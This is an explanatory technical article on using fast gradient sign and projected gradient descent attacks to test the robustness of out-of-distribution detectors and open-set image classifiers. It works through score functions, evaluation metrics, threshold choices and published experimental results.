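# Fast gradient sign attacks as a robustness test for outlier detectors and open-set classifiers

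## Classifiers that can reject an input, and the fast gradient sign method

A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one class on a fixed list. Some classifiers can also reject an input, either through a separate outlier detector that flags it as unlike the training data or through an "unknown" option in the classifier itself. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel of an image by the same small amount, up or down, whichever moves a chosen output of the network the most. Researchers use it as a quick test of whether these systems still reject an input after a small, deliberate change to it.

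### Why a fixed list of classes needs a way to refuse

A network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has ten outputs, one for each digit, and no output for an image that contains no digit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of random noise to such a network and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, and the mean confidence on those errors was 92.8%. The problem extends beyond noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that networks built from rectified linear units, the most common building block, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. These networks are piecewise linear. Far enough along a straight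 line, the network stays within one linear piece, and the gap between the leading class's score and the others normally grows with distance.

When a classifier rejects an input, the surrounding system can handle that input better than by acting on a prediction. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) mentions using a conservative fallback policy or referring the input to a human, in applications such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

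The part of a system that accepts or refuses is its rejection component. Inputs from the classes or distribution used in training are known inputs; the rest are unknown. The literature splits the task under several names. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, reserve "open-set recognition" for classes absent in training and "anomaly detection" for rare deviations within one distribution, and use "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" for any departure from the training data. The mechanism is nearly always the same. The component computes a familiarity score s(x), high for inputs that resemble the known ones, and compares it with a threshold τ:

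accept x if s(x) ≥ τ; refuse x if s(x) < τ

*Recursive Counterfactual Deconfounding for Object Recognition* (2023) describes an open-set classifier that assigns each accepted input to the known class with the largest output and labels every other input "unknown". Some open-set classifiers, such as OpenMax, recalibrate the outputs before applying this rule.

The designer usually sets τ using only known inputs, at a value that accepts a high fraction of them. This is convenient because nobody can list the unknown inputs in advance. But this method doesn't account for how many unknown inputs score just below τ, where a small change can raise their scores enough for the classifier to accept them.

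### Softmax, logit and energy scores

A classifier with K classes ends in K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, one per class, which practitioners call logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is usually 1; a larger value flattens the distribution. Three familiarity scores come straight from these quantities:

- the largest softmax probability, maxₖ pₖ(x)
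- the largest logit, maxₖ zₖ
- the negative energy, −E(x) = T·log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

The softmax score is the oldest of the three in this line of work. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that it is a poor measure of confidence on its own. Their MNIST network gave random noise a mean probability of 91%. They argued that known inputs tend to score higher still, so a well-placed threshold can separate them from unfamiliar inputs even when both score high.

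Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the largest softmax probability does not reflect the overall level of the logits. The other two scores, the largest logit and the negative energy, do. For example, logits of (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give a largest softmax probability of 0.987, but the largest logits are 10 and 5, and the negative energies are 10.01 and 5.01. The overall level is often informative. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposed the largest logit as the score for open-set classifiers because images from unknown classes tend to produce internal feature vectors of smaller magnitude, and softmax normalisation can hide this difference.

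*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) made the same argument for the energy score. With T = 1, the logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the largest logit plus E(x). For known inputs, the largest logit tends to be high and E(x) tends to be low, so the two partly cancel. The paper compares a photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a house number from another dataset. The softmax scores were 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. The negative energy is still close to the largest logit, since at T = 1 it exceeds it by at most log K, about 2.3 for ten classes.

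Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues had another reason to prefer the logit when there are many classes. ImageNet, a photograph collection that usually has a thousand classes, contains many that look alike. An ordinary photograph may split its probability among several of them and get a low softmax score, even though it belongs to a known class. Which score works best still depends on the model and the data. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the largest logit and a temperature-scaled softmax score as its two representative methods, and reports that the softmax score generally separates known from unknown inputs better.

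### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates known inputs from unknown ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs.

Suppose a tester has 20 known images and 5 unknown ones. Eighteen of the known images score above 9, one scores 6 and one scores 3. The unknown images score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. AUROC is the fraction of the 100 pairs of one known and one unknown image in which the known image scores higher. The eighteen high-scoring images score higher in all 90 of their pairs, the image at 6 in three of its five, and the image at 3 in one of its five. The total is 94 pairs, so AUROC is 0.94. For FPR95, the threshold has to accept 19 of the 20 known images,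 so it is set at 6. It also accepts the two unknown images that score 7 and 8, so FPR95 is 40%.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can still accept two in five unknown inputs, and published results show a similar discrepancy. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with an energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 over six unknown datasets fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, while average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. With house numbers as the unknown inputs, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC worsened from 91.89% to 90.96%.

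Attacks can push AUROC and FPR95 to values that ordinary benchmarks seldom produce. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. If an attack raises the scores of all five unknown images above those of every known image, the ranking is fully reversed, so AUROC falls to 0 and FPR95 rises to 100%. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack adds 4 to all 25 scores, AUROC stays at 0.94, and FPR95 stays at 40% if the tester recomputes the threshold from the shifted known images. A deployed system with its threshold fixed at 6, however, now accepts every image. A report on an attack therefore has to state which inputs the tester changed and whether the threshold moved with them.

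Research on outlier detection has mostly measured these quantities on unmodified inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that the field concentrates on unseen classes and often handles adversarial inputs poorly.

### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear score w·x, where x lists the n pixel values of an image and w holds one weight per pixel. A change η to the image adds w·η = Σᵢ wᵢηᵢ to the score. Suppose no pixel may change by more than a budget ε. Each term of the sum involves only one pixel, so the tester can maximise the terms separately, raising pixel i by ε if its weight is positive and lowering it by ε if its weight is negative. The best change is therefore η = ε·sign(w), which raises the score by ε·Σᵢ|wᵢ| = ε·m·n, where m is the mean absolute weight.

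Invisible changes can matter because their effects on the score add up across pixels, to a total of ε·m·n. Suppose an image has n = 1,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean absolute weight m is 0.01, and the budget ε is 8/255, which is eight brightness levels of an ordinary 8-bit image. Each pixel changes by at most about 3% of its range, but the score rises by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 1,000, or about 0.31. An unknown image that scored 0.2 below the threshold is now accepted. Random changes of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each pixel is randomly raised or lowered with equal probability, the typical shift is about 0.01, some thirty times smaller. The attack's effect also grows with the number of pixels, so with 150,000 pixel values and the same mean absolute weight, the shift would be about 47.

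A neural network is not linear, so the next step is to replace its objective with a linear approximation. Write J(θ, x, y) for the training cost of a network with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y. Near x,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient, the list of rates at which the cost changes as each pixel changes. The first term on the right does not depend on η. The second has the form of w·η with the gradient in place of the weights, so the linear argument applies unchanged and gives the attack:

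x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The formula needs only one run of backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients during training. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so a pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a huge gradient. This is optimal when the limit applies to each pixel separately, but if the limit were on the total Euclidean length of the change, the best direction would be the gradient itself.

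For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, no other change within the limit ε increases the loss more than FGSM does. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised a logistic regression model's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The same ε made a deeper MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of images, with a mean confidence of 97.6%. Because confidence was so high, a rejection threshold on the largest softmax probability would probably have accepted many of those images.

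Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. The strict form of this explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight path from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many of the network's linear pieces, more than paths in random directions tend to. FGSM can work without strict linearity, since the signs of the gradient at x only need to remain a roughly accurate guide to increasing the loss over a distance of ε. How often they do varies between models and has to be measured.

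The derivation does not require J to be the training cost. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) note in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* that J can be any objective an adversary wants to optimise. If J is a familiarity score, a step along the sign of its gradient raises the score and a step in the opposite direction lowers it.

### Projected gradient descent and its cost

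Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. The attack can follow a curved path, whereas FGSM's direction is fixed at the start. Testers often begin from a random point within the range and may restart several times. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) set α to 2.5·ε/N for N steps. With ten steps, each step is a quarter of ε, which is enough for a pixel to cross from one side of its range to the other.

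PGD takes more computation than FGSM because it needs one gradient per step per restart, while FGSM needs only one per image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured how much the extra gradients strengthen the attack against two classifiers that they had trained to withstand PGD, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and eight brightness levels for CIFAR-10.

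| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% | – |

The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy is ten percentage points higher under FGSM than under an attack that uses twenty gradients, so testing with FGSM alone would overstate its robustness. The gap can be much wider under gradient masking, where a model's gradients do not lead to the adversarial inputs that exist near a point.

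### What the tester knows

FGSM and PGD both assume white-box access, meaning that the tester knows the model's parameters and can differentiate through it. If the system can reject inputs, white-box access includes the component that rejects them. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes a white-box attacker as one who has access to the detector's decision rule and can try to cause a misclassification and evade the detector at the same time. A tester with black-box access cannot see the system's internals, and either queries the system repeatedly or computes the change to the input on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the original.

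Transferring the attack from a substitute model weakens it, and how much depends on the substitute. Against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, FGSM images computed on a separately trained copy left accuracy at 67.0%, compared with 56.1% under white-box access. When the substitute was a copy trained only on unmodified images, accuracy was 85.6%, close to the 87.3% without any attack. A system may therefore withstand transferred images only because the substitute was poor. White-box access gives a stricter robustness test, and it is suitable even where no real attacker would have the parameters, because a pass can't then be explained by the attacker's ignorance of them.

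A rejection component needs its own test because an attack can push the familiarity score across its threshold even when a robust classifier's choice among known classes doesn't change. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attack, using its largest softmax probability as the score. When they used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to target that score on both known and unknown images, AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.174.

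## Choosing the target: the classifier's loss or the detector's score

Two testers can run FGSM on the same system with the same budget and reach opposite conclusions about its robustness, because testers choose different objectives to differentiate, different images to change and different directions to push them in. Testers also disagree about how to set the threshold and which answer counts as correct.

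A detector might give three known images familiarity scores of 5, 6 and 7, and three unknown images scores of 2, 3 and 4. Every known image scores above every unknown one, so AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 4.5 sorts all six correctly. An attack that shifts scores by 4 can leave AUROC at 1 or reduce it to 0.22 or 0, depending on which images the tester changes.

### Differentiating the loss, the score or both

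In a classifier-loss attack, the tester differentiates the training cost J, so the rejection component does not affect the gradient. In a detector-aware attack, the objective includes the familiarity score s(x). In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of attacks on classifiers and detectors, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) stress that attacks meant to evade a detector follow the gradient of its score, not of the loss. One of their examples is an FGSM attack by Fort and colleagues on a detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest known class. The attack followed the gradient of the detector's score and cut the detector's AUROC by about 57%.

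For a detector that uses the largest softmax probability as its familiarity score, a single step can be the same in both attacks. The usual classification loss for an image with correct label y is J = −log p_y. If the classifier is right, p_y is the largest probability, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the score. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and taking a logarithm doesn't change them, so the step that raises the loss is the same step that lowers the score.

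The score may still end up higher. With two classes, the largest probability falls from, say, 0.9 to 0.5 as the loss rises, then climbs again as the wrong class becomes the more probable one. A large enough step can leave the image misclassified and scored as more familiar than before.

When the score is the largest logit, the two attacks differ from the start. The loss also rises when the logits of rival classes rise, so a classifier-loss attack changes some pixels to raise those logits, which does not lower the largest one.

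An attacker may want a known image to be both accepted and assigned to the wrong class. A weighted sum combines the two aims:

J(θ, x, y) + λ·s(x)

The weight λ decides which way a pixel moves when the loss and score gradients have opposite signs. If the loss gradient at a pixel is 0.5 and the score gradient is −0.2, then λ = 1 gives a sum of 0.3 and the pixel goes up, while λ = 5 gives −0.5 and it goes down. The sum is useless for a single step if s is the logarithm of the largest softmax probability and the classifier is right, because J then equals −s and the sum is (λ − 1)·s. The step is the ordinary loss attack when λ is below 1 and its reverse when λ is above 1, and the gradient is zero at λ = 1. An iterative attack can avoid this problem by crossing the decision boundary, because raising the wrong class's probability from there increases both the loss and the score. A tester limited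 to one step can instead raise the probability of one chosen wrong class.

Even a detector-aware attack can target the wrong score. *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning* (Megyeri, 2023) recommends attacking unknown images with the same score that the detector uses, since this measures the detector's worst-case performance. The supporting experiments used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to change both known and unknown images. They tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks on known images and averaged the AUROC values over 13 sets of unknown images.

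| Score used by the detector | PGD targets the negative energy | PGD targets the largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| Negative energy | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.52 | 0.34 |

A tester who attacked the energy detector through the softmax score would find that its ranking stays better than chance, but the matched attack, which targets the detector's own score, makes the ranking worse than chance. Megyeri found the matched attack strongest in all but one comparison, where AUROC changed by less than 0.001.

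Such a mismatch may also affect published comparisons between detectors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked several detectors on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps and a budget of just 1/255. The AUROC of the softmax detector fell from 91.61% to 10.34%. ODIN, which divides the logits by a temperature of 1,000 and slightly perturbs each image to raise its softmax score before scoring it, fell from 93.92% to 28.45%. But the attack on ODIN used the gradient of the ordinary softmax output, without the temperature or the perturbation, which may account for some of ODIN's apparent advantage under attack.

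### Which images to change, and in which direction

A false familiarity attack raises the score of an unknown image so that the detector accepts it. In Chen and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the detector accepts a slightly altered mailbox, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. A false novelty attack lowers the score of a known image so that the detector rejects it. In the same example, the detector rejects a real stop sign, and the car does not respond to it.

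One formula covers both attacks:

x′ = x + ε·d·sign(∇ₓs(x))

Here d is +1 for an unknown image and −1 for a known one. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule with the signs swapped, because its score is high for unknown images. The two conventions are easy to confuse, and a tester who mixes them up will push every image toward the correct side of the threshold and probably conclude that the detector is very robust.

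The six images show what different choices do. Each attack shifts the scores it targets by 4, and the threshold stays at 4.5.

| Attack | Known scores | Unknown scores | AUROC | Known accepted | Unknown accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Raise unknown | 5, 6, 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.22 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lower known | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.22 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
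| Raise unknown, lower known | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raise all | 9, 10, 11 | 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lower all | 1, 2, 3 | −2, −1, 0 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

When only the unknown scores rise, the known image at 7 scores above the unknown image at 6. Two other pairs tie and count as half each, so the AUROC is 2 out of 9, or 0.22. Lowering only the known scores gives the same AUROC. AUROC alone therefore can't distinguish the first attack, which makes the detector accept everything, from the second, which makes it refuse everything.

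Changing both the known and the unknown images is the harshest test because their scores move towards each other. The lowest known score and the highest unknown score are 1 apart. An attack on one group has to shift its scores by 1 to close that gap, but an attack on both only has to shift each group's scores by 0.5. In Megyeri's experiments, the softmax detector had an AUROC of 0.87 without an attack, 0.61 when PGD changed only the unknown images and 0.34 when it changed both groups.

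The choice can make published figures hard to compare. Karunanayake and colleagues list an AUROC of 88.94% for ATOM, a detector that learns from deliberately altered outliers, under PGD at 8/255 on unknown images. Mirzaei and colleagues measured 24.4% for ATOM at the same budget. They say their results for some earlier methods differ from the published ones because they used a larger budget and changed both known and unknown test images, while some earlier tests changed only one group. For ATOM the budget was the same, but the sets of unknown images differed, so changing both groups may not explain the whole gap.

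Attacking both the known and the unknown images gives a strict bound on the ranking, but it would be unusual for someone to tamper with every input. Under a fixed threshold, the share of unknown images that the detector accepts doesn't depend on what happens to the known images, so reporting the two error rates separately is more useful than reporting a single AUROC for both groups.

### Informed and uninformed attackers

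An attacker has to know which images are known and which are unknown to push their scores in opposite directions. Enevoldsen and colleagues call an attacker with this information informed. An uninformed attacker applies the same attack to every image, as in the last two rows of the table. In their experiments, raising every score largely preserved AUROC, while informed attacks on both groups reversed the ranking almost completely.

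Both kinds of attacker are realistic. Someone who submits a photograph of an object from outside the known classes usually knows that the object is unknown and only needs to raise its score. Someone who alters a whole stream of images without inspecting them is uninformed. With a fixed threshold, an uninformed attack can do serious damage even if AUROC doesn't change, as the "Raise all" row shows.

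Real attacks don't shift every score equally, so AUROC under an uninformed attack also depends on which group's scores move further. If an attack raises the unknown images' scores by 4 but the known images' scores by only 1, both groups score 6, 7 and 8, and AUROC falls to 0.5.

### The missing label of an unknown image

The classification loss needs a label, but an unknown image has no correct label among the classifier's known classes, so some testers use the class that the classifier predicts. Standard FGSM code raises the loss, which lowers the probability of that class. If the detector uses the softmax score, this makes the unknown image look less familiar and easier to detect. For a false familiarity attack, the tester has to lower the loss on the predicted class.

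Another option is to pick a known class at random and raise its probability. Megyeri describes how Sehwag and colleagues did this with unknown images, attacking a classifier that had an extra "background" class for them. A random target probably makes the attack harder than necessary, because the chosen class may have little in common with the image while another known class is already close to being predicted.

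With the extra class, K + 1, unknown images have their own label, and the detector can use 1 − p_{K+1} as its familiarity score. Raising the loss for that label lowers p_{K+1} and raises the score, so for this detector the classifier-loss attack on unknown images is also a detector-aware attack.

For classifiers without such a class, an objective can be defined without labels. Chen and colleagues attack softmax-based detectors with unknown images by lowering the entropy of the softmax probabilities, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. With ten classes, entropy is about 2.30 when all the probabilities are equal and 0 when one class has all the probability, so lowering it pushes the classifier towards a confident answer without specifying which one. For known images, they push the output towards equal probabilities, which also requires no class label.

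Enevoldsen and colleagues build their objectives from the logits. A false familiarity attack only needs to raise the largest logit, since one confident class is enough for the detector to accept an image. A false novelty attack is harder to design because a step that lowers the largest logit may leave another high enough for the image to be accepted. They therefore also tried lowering the sum of the exponentials of the logits, Σₖ exp(zₖ), which counts every class but gives the most weight to the highest logits. The logarithm of this sum is the negative energy at T = 1, so one FGSM step on the sum is identical to one step on the energy score.

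### Fixed and recalculated thresholds

A tester who recalculates the threshold after an attack can hide a failure of the deployed system. For example, an attack might raise all six scores by 4. If the tester then resets the threshold to 9, the detector still accepts all three known images and rejects all three unknown images, so the attack appears harmless. The deployed detector, whose threshold is still 4.5, accepts all three unknown images.

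Recalculating the threshold can also make one kind of failure look like another. When an attack lowers the scores of the known images to 1, 2 and 3, the deployed detector refuses every image, known or unknown. If the tester lowers the threshold to 1 so that the detector accepts the known images again, it also accepts all three unknown images. The tester then reports that the detector fails by accepting unknown images, although the attack did not change those images and the deployed detector refuses them.

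Chen and colleagues define detection error as the average of two rates, the share of known images refused and the share of unknown images accepted, and report the lowest value that any threshold can achieve. This value can't exceed 50%, because a threshold that accepts everything refuses none of the known images and accepts all of the unknown ones. Under attack, the softmax detector's detection error on CIFAR-10 rose from 14.06% to 50.00%, so no threshold did better than accepting or refusing everything. With a fixed threshold, the error can reach 100%. This happens to the six images at a threshold of 4.5 when the attacker lowers the known images' scores and raises the unknown images' scores.

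A fixed threshold is the right choice for predicting how a deployed system will behave, because the operator can't recalculate it on attacked known images without first knowing which images those are. Recalculating the threshold is still useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether the attacked scores contain enough information to separate the two groups.

### Accepting or flagging a perturbed known image

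Testers also disagree about what a detector should do with a known image after someone alters it. Chen and colleagues argue that a small change preserves what the image shows, so the detector should still accept an altered known image, such as a stop sign, and still refuse an altered unknown one.

Karunanayake and colleagues call this aim robust OOD detection. If g(x) is 1 when the detector accepts an image and 0 when it refuses it, the requirement for every change δ within the budget is:

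g(x + δ) = 1 if x is known; g(x + δ) = 0 if x is unknown

The survey distinguishes this from unified robustness, which aims to protect a system against both adversarial and unknown inputs with a single approach. Here the attacks target the classifier instead of the detector, and the unknown images are unmodified. In most such methods, the classifier should give a known image the same label before and after the change, f(x + δ) = f(x), and the detector should reject unknown images. This requirement doesn't specify what the detector should do with the altered image. Other methods under the same name try to detect adversarial images along with unknown ones, sometimes with different weights or thresholds for each. For these methods, flagging an altered known image is a success. Lorenz and colleagues' study of sixteen detectors also examines whether the detectors flag FGSM images.

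Chen and colleagues' definition suits a system whose classifier can withstand the attack, because refusing an altered stop sign that the classifier still recognises discards a correct answer. If the attack makes the classifier read the sign as a speed limit, flagging the image is safer than accepting it.

Chen and colleagues tested their view by running PGD at 1/255 against the classifier's loss and counting how many of the resulting images nine detectors flagged as unknown. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the detectors flagged between 4.02% and 12.95% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10, and between 0.06% and 8.08% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A threshold set on unmodified known images would flag 5% of them anyway, so several detectors hardly reacted to the attack. The softmax detector had the 0.06% rate, which is so far below 5% that it suggests the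 attack made images look more familiar. This would happen if PGD had pushed them past the decision boundary into confident wrong answers.

The paper takes these low rates as evidence that adversarial images with small changes are closer to known data than to unknown data. This evidence is weak because it relies on detectors that changes of the same size fool in the paper's main experiments. The results also don't establish whether a detector should flag these images. Someone who wants them flagged could read the CIFAR-10 figures as a miss rate of 87% to 96%.

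The same detector can therefore pass under one definition and fail under the other. Suppose a classifier-loss attack makes the classifier mislabel all three known images in the example, and their scores change from 5, 6 and 7 to 4.8, 5.5 and 7.2. With the threshold at 4.5, the detector accepts all three. Chen and colleagues' definition counts all three decisions as correct, while a definition based on detecting adversarial images counts them as misses. If the scores had fallen to 1, 2 and 3, the detector would have refused all three images and the two verdicts would be reversed.

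### A specification that another tester can repeat

Mirzaei and colleagues describe their PGD test in enough detail to serve as a model. They used a budget of 8/255 for low-resolution images and 2/255 for high-resolution ones, with 1,000 steps of size 2.5·ε/1,000 and ten random restarts. They also state the signed objective and that they changed both groups. An FGSM test needs fewer settings, but its description should be just as explicit. For a false familiarity attack on a detector that uses the largest logit, a complete specification could read:

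- Data and model: the trained weights, any preprocessing, and the exact sets of known and unknown test images.
- Objective: the largest logit, which is also the detector's own score, with no class label.
- Images and direction: raise the score of every unknown image and leave the known images unmodified. The attacker is informed.
- Step: one step of 8/255 from the original image, then clip each pixel to the valid range.
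- Threshold: the value that accepts 95% of a separate set of unmodified known images, fixed before the attack.
- Correct answer: refuse every unknown image, whether or not the attack has changed it.
- Results: AUROC and the share of unknown images accepted, before and after the attack, together with the share of unmodified known images refused.

A false novelty test needs its own specification, in which the attack alters known images and pushes the detector's score in the opposite direction. If the test uses the classifier's loss instead, the specification must also state whether the detector should accept or flag the altered images.

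## One-step attacks on softmax and logit scores

Softmax and logit scores are natural first targets for FGSM because the classifier already computes them and backpropagation gives their gradients. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) predicted in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that such an attack would easily hide an unknown object from a detector that uses the largest logit. The prediction follows from their explanation of why that score works.

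### The familiarity hypothesis

The last layer of a classifier receives a list of activations h₁, h₂, …, each of which measures how strongly some learned pattern appears in the image. Apart from a constant, the logit of class k is a weighted sum of them:

zₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼhⱼ

An object from an unknown class has fewer of the patterns the network learned for the known classes, so fewer of the activations with positive weights are high and all the logits tend to be low. According to the familiarity hypothesis, the largest logit separates known from unknown images mainly because unknown images lack these familiar features, rather than because the network responds to new ones.

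Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted activations above 1. Images from the six known classes had about ten each, and images from the other four classes had about six. They then blurred only the objects in photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset in which objects are outlined, to find which activations depended on the object rather than the background. In the unknown image with the lowest score, features that respond to an object's presence and have positive weights accounted for a drop of 6.23 in the logit, relative to the average known image. All other object-related features together accounted for about 1.3. The same type of positively weighted feature explained nearly all the variation in score across the 857 unknown images.

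Blurring the objects in known images cut the detector's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, although it added no unknown objects. A detector of this kind also makes the opposite error, missing an unknown object when a familiar one appears beside it, because the familiar object keeps the largest logit high.

FGSM might make unknown images look known, and known images look unknown, without visibly changing the objects. Dietterich and Guyer expected it to be "very easy" to raise the logit of at least one class, which would make an unknown image look known, but said only that it "may" be possible to lower enough logits to make a known image look unknown. For example, with logits of 10, 9 and 2, raising the first by 4 raises the maximum logit by 4, but lowering it by 4 lowers the maximum by only 1, unless the second falls too.

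*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) has since added an "attenuation hypothesis", which holds that small weights in a trained network suppress some features that would help distinguish known from unknown classes. If so, the activations contain evidence of novelty that is lost in the logits.

### Four objectives on TinyImageNet

Enevoldsen and colleagues tested the prediction on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, 20 known and 180 unknown. They attacked a VGG32, a lightweight convolutional network, using weights that the developers of the largest-logit score had published. Across five choices of known classes, these networks classified an average of 84.2% of known test images correctly. The attack results come from the first choice. With the largest logit as the familiarity score, AUROC was 0.83 before any attack.

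They differentiated four objectives:

| Objective | Formula | Used to | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | maxₖ zₖ | raise or lower scores | It is the detector's own score |
| 2-norm of the logits | √(Σₖ zₖ²) | raise or lower scores | It includes the other logits but gives the largest ones more weight |
| Log of the largest softmax probability | log maxₖ pₖ | raise scores | ODIN uses it to modify images |
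| Sum of exponentials | Σₖ exp(zₖ) | lower scores | It keeps falling as logits become negative |

The gradient of each objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits, and the weights determine which way each pixel moves. Suppose the logits are 8, 6 and −4. The largest-logit objective uses only the first. The sum of exponentials gives the first about 88% of the weight and the second about 12%, so for a confident prediction this objective is close to the largest-logit objective. The 2-norm weights the three logits in the proportions 8, 6 and −4. This gives the second logit much more influence, but a step that reduces the norm also tends to push the negative logit up towards zero.

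If the logit with the largest absolute value is negative, increasing the 2-norm makes that logit more negative and may not raise the score. Enevoldsen and colleagues rarely saw this happen.

The softmax objective increases the top class's lead over the other classes. In the example, it gives the first two logits nearly equal and opposite weights, so an attack can widen the lead by lowering the second logit without raising the first. This makes the objective a poor match for a detector that uses the largest logit.

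### The same attack on every image

Enevoldsen and colleagues used an uninformed attack to raise every score. The median rose above the 99th percentile of the original scores, but AUROC changed relatively little. When they tried to lower every score, the median never fell below the original 1st percentile, but AUROC fell sharply.

The raising attack raised the scores of known and unknown images together, while the lowering attack tended to reduce the scores of known images more. Under the familiarity hypothesis, this may be because a known image has more active familiar features for the lowering attack to suppress, while an unknown image's logits are already low. Enevoldsen and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

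Among the attacks that raised scores, the largest-logit objective raised them the most, but the softmax objective reduced AUROC the most. An uninformed attack doesn't target the ranking that AUROC measures, so the objective that best matches the detector's score won't necessarily reduce AUROC the most.

For the lowering attacks, the largest-logit objective gave the lowest AUROC at budgets below 0.1. At a budget of about 0.3, all three objectives brought AUROC to about 0.5, and the 2-norm objective lowered it further at larger budgets. The results at 0.3 are weak evidence of vulnerability to subtle perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about 77 of 255 brightness levels, and Enevoldsen and colleagues note that very large budgets produce visibly noisy images with essentially random scores.

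After the raising attack, a detector with a fixed threshold that accepts 95% of unmodified known images would accept at least half of the unknown images, and probably many more. Enevoldsen and colleagues do not report this number, but we can infer it from their medians. The attack put the median unknown image above the 99th percentile of the original test scores, which is far above the threshold.

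The medians aren't enough to tell how many known images a fixed threshold would reject under the lowering attack. Many unknown images in the original test set have low scores, so the 1st percentile of the original scores is likely to be well below the threshold. The median known image could therefore fall below the threshold without coming near that percentile.

### Informed attacks

For the informed tests, Enevoldsen and colleagues used the largest-logit objective to raise unknown images' scores and the 2-norm to lower known images' scores. They compared FGSM with an iterative attack based on RPROP, an optimisation method that adapts the step size separately for every pixel and colour channel. The table gives the AUROC after each attack, with the budget in brackets.

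| Attack | FGSM | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Raise unknown images (false familiarity) | 0.12 (ε = 0.07) | 0.01 (ε = 0.07) |
| Lower known images (false novelty) | 0.34 (ε = 0.04) | 0.06 (ε = 0.07) |

One false familiarity step lowers the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.12, which confirms the first half of Dietterich and Guyer's prediction for this network. The second half partly holds, since an AUROC of 0.34 means that attacked known images usually score below unmodified unknown ones.

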